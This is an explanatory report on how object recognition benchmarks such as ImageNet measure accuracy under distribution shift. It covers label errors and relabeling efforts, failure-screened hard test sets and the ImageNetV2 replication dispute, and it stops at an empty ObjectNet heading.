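# Object recognition accuracy and robust scene understanding under changed conditions

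## What recognition benchmarks measure and what distribution shift means

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision concerned with naming the things in an image. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled photographs that anyone can use to score a system and compare it with earlier ones. Image classifiers have scored very high on the best-known benchmark, ImageNet, since about 2015. These scores do not establish whether the systems can recognise the same objects in an unfamiliar place, from an odd angle or in poor light. Nor do they establish whether the systems are capable of scene understanding, which means working out what a scene contains, how its parts relate and what follows from that. People who put such a system into a car or a hospital depend on both abilities, but they often have a benchmark score well before they have direct evidence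 about either.

### How ImageNet works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study, breaks a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset divided into training and test images, a metric, and a public ranking of scores. ImageNet's learning problem is to assign each photograph to the correct one of 1,000 object classes.

The full ImageNet database is much larger, with 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The 1,000 classes come from a contest that ran every year from 2010 to 2017 on a subset of the database, and researchers usually mean this subset when they write "ImageNet". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes how they built the subset. They picked classes so that none contained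 another, and in 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to force finer distinctions. For each class they sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translation. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared each candidate image with a definition of the class and voted on whether it showed the object. Harder classes needed more votes, because people agree sooner on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. From 2012 the set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Outside the contest, the validation images became the usual test.

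Each photograph has only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. A picture of a strawberry beside an apple may therefore be labelled "strawberry", and a program that answers "apple" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one. To reduce this problem, the contest allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none did. Later research mostly reports top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which a model's first answer matches the label. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though later audits found many more problems.

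The winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests relied on hand-designed image features and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and a year later the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same kind. The winning error then fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification contest.

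A human annotator who had practised on the validation images had an error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a model with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human one. The paper also cautioned that a better score on this dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

### What a score estimates

The reason for that caution is partly statistical. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label, and let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average loss over the test images is the empirical error. Researchers want to know the expected error under the distribution P that the test images came from:

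R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

This is the probability that f gets a fresh image from P wrong, so top-1 accuracy is an estimate of 1 − R(f, P). Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet easily has enough, since at 80% accuracy, 50,000 independent images give the true figure to within about 0.35 percentage points at 95% confidence. Independence from the model is less certain, because researchers have spent years choosing designs by their results on the same images. The single-distribution requirement limits the score to P, which is whatever a particular set of search engines, queries and voters produced at a particular time. That is much narrower than all photographs of the world.

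Suppose the classifier now meets images from another distribution Q, say from a camera at a new site. Its expected error there is

R(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

The classifier and the loss are the same as before, but the law of large numbers ties the test average only to R(f, P). Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, the new error R(f, Q) could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The usual practice of randomly splitting one pool of images hides this problem because it makes the training and test data alike. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose keeping data from different places or times in separate "environments", each with its own expected error, and judging a model by its highest error across them.

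Wildlife cameras provide a clean measurement of the gap. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on animal photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine new cameras in the same region, using the same 15 animal classes. Top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the images to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new sites was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites and probably does not explain the difference. The network dates from 2018, but the dataset is still in use, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from African savanna to test models across continents.

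### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is later used on. A natural shift comes from unmodified photographs taken in a different way or at a different place or time, while a synthetic shift comes from editing or rendering images, for example by adding blur. Statisticians also sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions, with p for the old distribution and q for the new one.

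Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but the correct label for any given image stays the same (q(y|x) = p(y|x)). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A cow seen at night should still be labeled a cow, but the brightness and contrast of the image are unlike anything in the training set.

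Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but each class looks the same as before, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* mention a population that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs. A model that is right on 95% of dogs and 75% of cats would go from 85% accuracy on the even mix to 93% on the new one without any change to the model. ImageNet is exposed to this effect because its validation set has exactly 50 images of every class, and classes are almost never equally common in real settings.

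In concept shift, the distribution of images stays the same but the correct labels change, so q(x) = p(x) but q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). In the earlier example of a strawberry beside an apple, if a second team labels the same photographs by the largest object in view, some labels change from "strawberry" to "apple". A model that matched every old label then makes errors on the same photographs.

Real distribution shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Images from a camera at a new site usually have both new backgrounds and a different mix of animals, so a drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause.

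### Shortcuts

Some models lose more accuracy than others under the same shift, often because of what they have learned to rely on. Beery and colleagues illustrated this with a commercial image tagger. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a picture of cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues turned the case into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels.

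Suppose a test has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One classifier labels images by background color alone, with "cow" for green and "camel" for beige.

| Photographs | Benchmark test | Evenly mixed test | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | cow (right) |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 250 | camel (wrong) |
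| Camel on sand | 475 | 250 | camel (right) |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 250 | cow (wrong) |
| Correct answers | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | |

The classifier scores 95% on the benchmark but 50%, which is chance level, when the backgrounds are evenly mixed. A second classifier that uses the animal's shape scores 90% on any background. It ranks five points below the first on the benchmark but forty points above it on the mixed test. Collecting more test images in which the background matches the animal 95% of the time would only make the misleading ranking more certain.

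A cue like the grass, which predicts the label in the benchmark but not in general, is called a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) deliberately created one by training a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each distinguished stars from moons in the training images, so no test with the same layout could have revealed which of them the network used.

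The cow and camel proportions also appear in a real dataset, Waterbirds, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes as birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while in the test images each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The ratio of waterbirds to landbirds also differs between training and test, so *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats the dataset as a probable mixture of covariate and label shift.

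Relying on context is sometimes reasonable. People recognise objects faster in settings where they expect them, and if a camera will only ever film pastures, grass is decent evidence of a cow. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the conditions in which the model is meant to work, and a benchmark score doesn't show what those conditions are.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

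Accounts of progress in computer vision often fail to distinguish three claims: that a model names the objects in benchmark photographs, that it names them under changed conditions, and that it understands scenes. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to distinguish them using validity theory, the part of psychology that deals with what one may conclude from a test score. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, and hold that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. The same ImageNet result can therefore be good evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another.

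The claim that a model can name objects in benchmark photographs requires the least evidence. Sound labels and a fair held-out test are enough, because the claim covers only images drawn from P. This is a generalisation inference, and Freiesleben and Zezulka judge it well supported for ImageNet, apart from the concern about reused test images.

Claiming that a model copes with changed conditions is an extrapolation, and supporting it requires measuring accuracy on other distributions and stating which change each one represents. Success on night photographs is no evidence of success on unusual angles. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the ImageNet record mixed, because models mostly keep their ranking from one dataset to another while their absolute accuracy often drops sharply. They conclude that the scores support claims about which model is better, but that one should be wary of claims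 about how often a model will be right. The ranking may be enough for tracking research, but a hospital also needs to know the error rate, which the ranking does not provide.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test of distribution shift should contain a clear change, have a well-defined right answer and be one that most current models fail. The last requirement helps researchers find weaknesses, but a test chosen because models fail it is a poor guide to how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

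Recognition benchmarks are even further from measuring scene understanding. A photograph of a beagle chasing a man and one of a man chasing a beagle can both carry the label "beagle". Because the label doesn't record who is chasing whom, a model could score 100% without detecting it. Validity theory requires the learning problem to capture the essentials of the ability being measured. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet does this tolerably for image classification, though they have reservations about the metric, which gives full marks to the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. ImageNet fails the requirement completely as a measure of scene understanding. Measuring that ability takes questions about number, position, relation and consequence that can't be answered from a list of the objects or from the wording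 of the question. Geirhos and colleagues adapt an old rule from animal psychology, that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well.

### Three families of model

The evidence concerns three families of model, which researchers have to test in somewhat different ways. A supervised classifier trains on images with class labels and produces one score for each class in a fixed list, so it can only answer with a class from that list. The 2012 winner and its successors in the contest are supervised classifiers.

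Image-text models, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP (2021), are trained on pictures paired with captions to score how well an image matches a piece of text. A researcher can classify a photograph by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a camel", and choosing the class whose caption scores highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it works without training on the test's own classes.

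A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Current general-purpose AI models are of this type. They can answer questions about counts and relations as well as name objects, which makes them well suited to tests of scene understanding. Scoring them on a benchmark such as ImageNet also requires deciding which class each free-form answer corresponds to.

The families also differ in what counts as a shift. For a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet, P is at least roughly known. Image-text and vision-language models usually learn from very large web collections, which may already include night scenes, cartoons and cows on beaches. A set of photographs can therefore be far from ImageNet but quite close to the model's training data, in which case a good score is weaker evidence that the model can handle conditions absent from that data.

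## Checking the benchmark labels

Wrong labels distort top-1 accuracy and can either lower or raise it. A model loses credit when it correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph, and it can gain credit for a false answer if it has learned the labellers' habits. ImageNet's organisers found almost no wrong labels in a spot check, but people who have since reviewed the 50,000 validation images estimate that more than one in ten labels are wrong.

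### The first relabelings

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, traced many label errors to ImageNet's practice of showing workers a photograph with only one proposed class and asking whether that class was present. A worker who isn't offered "feather boa" as an alternative can mistake a feather boa for a quill. The class list also contains near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", whose photographs show the same things.

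The team used six image models to propose alternative labels. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it, and asked five people to judge every proposed label for the other 24,889 images. This left 46,837 images with at least one accepted label, and the team dropped the rest. Their measure, ReaL accuracy, counts an answer as correct if it matches any of an image's accepted labels. When they plotted ReaL accuracy against original accuracy, the slope was 0.86 for the weaker half of the models they tested and 0.51 for the stronger half, so the same gain in original accuracy came with a smaller gain in ReaL accuracy among the stronger models.

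One reason was that models had learned which of several correct answers the old labels tended to give. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading model had made on 20,000 validation images that already had multiple accepted labels. A panel of five sometimes researched what an image showed. In one case they identified a bridge in the background, worked out the city and looked up its taxis to confirm that a yellow car was a taxi. They decided that 298 of the apparent mistakes (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the label. Of the 378 real mistakes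 that remained, about 40% were major errors that would be obvious to a person who knew the classes.

### ReImageNet

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough relabeling so far. The team, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, trained seven annotators and relabeled the validation set from scratch. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes. Before labeling a group, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote down what each class actually contained, because the official names can mislead. The "tiger cat" class, for example, includes striped tabby cats, wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

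Annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out on first viewing. The team had originally asked for every visible object, but dropped this because the labels depended on how long an annotator was willing to zoom in. Software suggested boxes and displayed the 20 classes that an image-text model ranked highest. The team revised its rules as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. A second pass, in which annotators see suggestions from general-purpose models, was still under way at publication, but the team expected only minor changes.

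About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. More than one label is valid for 33.3% of all images.

The team then rescored ten models, leaving out the images with no valid label. The table below shows six of these models. Its last two columns cover only images with a single valid label, split by whether the original label was right.

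| Model | Family | Original labels | Corrected labels | One valid label, original right | One valid label, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image-text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | vision-language | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
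| Qwen3-VL | vision-language | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | vision-language | 69.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 45.9% |

General-purpose models gain five or six points from the corrections, while the best supervised classifier gains almost nothing. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7, so label errors explain a little over a quarter of it. The rest of the gap remains even on photographs with only one valid label, which the annotators confirmed. General-purpose models trail specialised classifiers at this task, at least up to GPT-5.4, though OpenAI has since released newer models. The task suits the specialised classifiers because they were trained on more than a million photographs from the same collection, sorted into the same 1,000 classes.

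That training also seems to have taught them some of the collection's mistakes. On photographs whose original label was wrong, the order of the families reverses and GPT-5.4 leads EVA-02 by more than ten points. According to the published figures, EVA-02 matched the original labels on about 43,940 photographs. Where the original label was valid, it got 42,570 photographs right under the corrected labels, so at most that many of its matches were with valid labels. On at least about 1,370 photographs, it gave the same wrong answer as the original label, which added nearly three points to its original score. It lost those points under the corrected labels but gained about as many on photographs where the original label was wrong and it had named an object that was in the picture, so its total barely changed.

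The corrected labels are also uncertain. The annotators were not wildlife experts, all came from European backgrounds, and may have been swayed by the suggestions they saw. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReImageNet with the 2020 relabeling and found that, for 86% of images, they agree on whether the original label is right. Excluding images whose annotators were unsure, Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to the 2020 relabeling. It seems safer to read the 12% as somewhere above a tenth than as an exact rate.

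### How the answer format changes a score

A vision-language model answers in words, so its ImageNet score also depends on how researchers ask the question and interpret the reply. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a sample of 625 images. It matched the original label 99.6% of the time when it chose between that label and three random wrong ones. The figure fell to 90.7% when the three wrong options were classes that EVA-02, another vision model, often confuses with the labeled class, and to 74.7% when GPT-4o was given the full list of 1,000 classes.

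In the free-answer format, the model describes the main object without a list of classes, and a separate text model picks the class name closest in meaning. GPT-4o's score in this format, on a larger set of 31,250 images, ranged from 63.9% to 70.9% depending on which text model did the matching and how the researchers worded the class names. When models are given a list, they sometimes reply with a class that isn't on it. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. Matching these replies to the nearest listed class, instead of marking them wrong, raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 9.3 points. The order of the images also affected accuracy. When the researchers sent GPT-4o ten photographs of the same class in one request, it tended to repeat a single answer, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%.

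GPT-5.4's 77.6% comes from the free-answer format. On corrected labels, GPT-4o scored about five points higher with a list than with free answers, while Qwen3-VL scored about two points lower. It is therefore hard to predict how a list would affect GPT-5.4's score, but a gain as large as GPT-4o's would still leave GPT-5.4 around nine points behind EVA-02.

The gap varies across classes. Kisel and colleagues also used 159 images that an expert had relabelled from four classes in the weasel family, where the original labels are especially poor. For instance, almost every image labelled "black-footed ferret" shows a domestic ferret. On this small sample, EVA-02 beat GPT-4o by 73.6% to 64.2% with the original labels, but GPT-4o led by 84.3% to 80.5% with the expert's labels.

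### Cropping to the object

Researchers can also use the boxes in ImageNet's new annotations to test how much a model depends on an object's surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut out every boxed object, producing 96,051 crops that each covered a third of the original image on average, and scored models on each crop separately. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops, a loss of 33.5 points. SigLIP 2 lost 17.6 points and Gemma 4 lost 15.7. Gemma 4, which had trailed EVA-02 by 16 points on whole images, scored slightly higher than it on the crops.

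The test changes several things besides the background, so the 33 points can't be read as the share of EVA-02's accuracy that comes from the background. The model can name any of the valid objects in a whole image, but it has to name one particular object in a crop. Many crops also enlarge things that were small or off to the side, and a supervised classifier rarely saw pictures like that in training.

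Two variants help to separate these effects. When the team scored only the largest object in each image, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points and Gemma 4 lost 5.6. The other variant expanded each crop as far as possible without touching another box. These crops each contained one annotated object and covered 82% of the image on average, but EVA-02 still lost 13.6 points and Gemma 4 lost 9.6. Because the crops kept most of the background, much of the drop in the main result probably comes from the stricter scoring and the less prominent objects. Supervised classifiers lost more than Gemma 4 in every version, which suggests that they rely more on whole, typically framed scenes. However, Gemma 4 was the only general-purpose model tested, so this is weak evidence about such models in general.

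Using the surroundings to identify an object is sometimes necessary rather than a shortcut. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, one with a festival in the background and the other with a beach. The first is presumably body paint and the second sunscreen, and even people would need the background to tell them apart.

### Errors in test sets built from ImageNet

Many robustness tests apply ImageNet's 1,000 classes to new pictures, so they can share its muddled class definitions. Volkov and colleagues estimated the resulting label errors without relabeling the test images. They measured how often the label was contradicted when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. Then they subtracted the rate at which the two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet, as judged by the corrected labels.

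ImageNetV2 is a later repeat of ImageNet's collection process. When the models agreed on an answer, it contradicted the ImageNetV2 label 11.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% on ImageNet. Over the 6,801 images where the models agreed, the difference comes to about 436 wrong labels among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. The same calculation gives 2,861 wrong labels among the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and 436 among 18,574 photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied positions and rooms.

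The team calls these estimates lower bounds, but they are only lower bounds if the two models make the same mistakes no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for drawings and odd viewpoints, where both models might misread a picture in the same way. The estimate for ImageNetV2 has independent support, since a human relabeling that Guo used found 11.9% of the dataset's labels wrong.

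### Failure screens

When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers often build a harder one with a failure screen, which keeps the images that models still get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used one to make ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They threw out a photograph if either network named it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, and finally picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads became 8,925 after the failure screen, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the manual selection.

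The finished set has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people classify about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, scored around 2%. ResNet-50 also scores close to zero, but this is because the photographs were chosen from those it had misclassified.

Later work suggests that framing is part of what makes ImageNet-A difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, pointed to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds, and reached 53.95% accuracy by adding a component that first locates the object. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each picture and cropping to the centre. A better score on ImageNet-A can therefore come from better framing, without any improvement at recognising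 unusual objects. The set is also no longer very hard, as the best of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested in 2026 got 91.5% of a 600-image sample right.

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard as a test that zooming could not solve. They gave a CLIP model 324 views of each image from seven existing datasets, combining 36 zoom levels with nine positions, and collected images that the model misclassified in every view. The benchmark has 10,980 images, about half of them from ImageNet.

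This approach also picks out mislabelled images, because models repeatedly fail on those too. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, using corrected labels from ReImageNet. All 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis got the same 1,892 images wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single kind of object, which are the images a hard benchmark is meant to contain.

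A short formula describes what happens. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that survive the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. In a set of N images, πN have wrong labels and πcN of those survive. Dividing by the fN survivors gives

error rate among survivors = πc / f.

With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and an error rate of 61%, c is 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. The same reasoning for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. For every 10,000 images, this means:

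| | Before the screen | After the screen | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1,110 | 232 | 21% |
| Correct label | 8,890 | 148 | 1.7% |
| All images | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |

The screen removes most of the mislabelled images, but it removes a much larger share of the correctly labelled ones, so most of the images that survive are mislabelled. A mislabelled image is about twelve times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. Guo found that each time a screen halves the number of survivors, the error rate among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Screens built from other families of model followed nearly the same curve on ImageNet's images. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were mislabelled, compared with the 46% that the curve predicted.

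### How far the two hard benchmarks are affected

When Guo reran ImageNet-Hard's rule on the validation set, 53.6% of the images it kept had wrong labels, fairly close to the 47.3% that the curve predicted. For ImageNet-A's rule, the curve predicted 60.4%, but the figure was 24.1%. This appears to be because ImageNet-A lets models choose among only 200 classes. That prevents many mistakes on both correctly and wrongly labelled images, so the rule keeps few images, but those it keeps are no more likely to be mislabelled than they would be with all 1,000 classes.

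The published benchmarks were also cleaned by hand, so their labels need a separate check. Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with debatable labels from ImageNet-Hard and estimated that 14.7% of the rest were still faulty. According to ReImageNet's annotations, 32% of the images that came from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, one annotator working without model suggestions found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images that could be decided (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That is not measurably higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole, probably in part because of the manual selection. However, the annotator marked another 60 images as unclear, and the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how they are counted.

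Guo also asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the same labels. Together they caught only one of the 14 errors the annotator had found in ImageNet-A, but about two thirds of those in the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet.

Label errors on this scale need not change model rankings much. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo rescored the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that are present. The top model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for answers once marked wrong but lost nearly as much for answers that had matched false labels. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. A more lenient method, which adds the new labels but keeps the old ones, raises the same model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Most of that eight-point increase seems to come from the leniency.

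Corrections matter more for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. For 22 image-text models on the whole of ImageNet-Hard, correcting the labels raises the average from −3.7 points to +2.1, so the models go from looking less robust than supervised classifiers of equal ImageNet accuracy to looking more robust. This reversal is fragile because it depends on the half of the dataset where AI judges supplied the corrections and an image-text model had helped to propose the candidate labels. On the half with human corrections, the average rises from −12.5 to −8.4 but stays negative. Guo suggests, but has not tested, that ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels may penalize image-text models most because CLIP did the screening.

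A screen can still find hard images if people check the labels of the images it selects. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 for which both relabelings confirmed the original label as the only valid one. Another 36 models, not used in the screen, averaged 22% accuracy on the unchecked images, 44% on the checked ones, and 79% on the full validation set.

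## Testing on newly collected photographs

If researchers select test images because models get them wrong, the results partly reflect that selection. They can avoid this by fixing a collection procedure in advance and testing models on whatever photographs it produces. Some teams have copied ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could, while others kept familiar object classes but changed where the photographs came from or who took them. Accuracy usually fell, and much of the later debate has been about why.

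### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning on the same validation images had inflated ImageNet scores. They collected 10,000 new images, named ImageNetV2, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which ImageNet's builders had also searched. They used only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given class.

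At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. A clear photograph of a goldfish scores close to 1, while a confusing or wrongly labelled one scores much lower. The team mixed some original validation images into the same grids, so they had selection frequencies for both sets. For each class, they drew ten new pictures whose frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals'. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The team then removed incorrect pictures by hand.

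Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the 2012 contest winner fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The lower score is between the winning contest scores of 2013 and 2014, so the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues divided it into three parts:

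drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the inflation in accuracy that comes from tuning models on the old test images. The distribution gap is the effect of systematic differences between the old and new pictures. Sampling error is random variation in which images were selected, and with 10,000 images it amounts to about one point either way. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If tuning were the main cause of the loss, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning. This counts against overfitting that grows over time, although it doesn't exclude a constant loss shared by every model.

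The remaining possible cause was the choice of pictures. To measure its effect, the team built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

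Accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though they all came from the same source and had passed the same manual check. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of the matched set. By this measure the matched images should have been no harder than ImageNet's, but models did far worse on them.

### The dispute over selection frequency

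Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this puzzle to noise in the workers' votes. They compared the matching step to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains only coins that always land heads and another only fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will come up heads every time. Those coins match the first pile in measured heads, but they are still fair, and ten more flips would reveal it.

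Flickr's unfiltered pictures resemble the fair coins, because many of them show the class poorly or not at all. ImageNet's builders had already removed most such pictures from their set. When a picture from each source gets a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr picture is more likely to have had a lucky set of voters. In symbols, let s be the true selection frequency and ŝ the frequency measured from a few workers. Bayes' rule gives

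p(s | ŝ) = p(s) · p(ŝ | s) / p(ŝ).

The term p(s), which describes how common each true frequency is in the source, differs between Flickr and ImageNet. A Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture with the same measured frequency therefore have different true frequencies on average.

Engstrom and colleagues considered a simple case where true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. With n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows ImageNet's distribution, as intended, and the rest follows Flickr's. If α and β are both 2, the average true frequency is 0.60 in ImageNet and 0.50 on Flickr. With ten workers, 71% of the matched set follows ImageNet's distribution, and the set's average is 0.57. With 40 workers the average rises to 0.59, and it reaches 0.60 only in the limit of infinitely many workers.

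The team then measured the real images again, this time with 40 workers each. ImageNet's average selection frequency was 85.2% and ImageNetV2's was 80.7%, so the new set's two-point lead had become a deficit of more than four points. Both figures were higher than in the first study, probably because of stricter worker screening. To check that the changed setup had not created the deficit, the team also rebuilt the matched set from the original votes, using five workers' votes per picture instead of ten. This increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as the noise explanation predicts.

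They also estimated what accuracy would have been if ImageNetV2 had the same true frequencies as ImageNet. Reweighting by the 40-worker measurements reduced the 11.7-point drop to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, and two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The team prefers the last figure, which is accurate to plus or minus 1.5 points. Some correction is clearly needed, but its size depends on the statistical method.

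The two teams disagree less than they first appear to. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues explained how a careful procedure could have made them so. Models did misclassify the 10,000 new photographs more often than the old ones, but most of the drop in accuracy is no longer evidence that models fail on new pictures that are as easy as the old ones. The remaining few points could come from other differences between the sets or from tuning on the old test, and the correction cannot separate the two.

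The drop has since become smaller for some models. According to figures collected in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about six points. CLIP dates from 2021, so the drop may be different for 2026 models. Improvement is also becoming harder to measure on ImageNetV2, because many of the remaining errors are on mislabelled images.

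### ObjectNet

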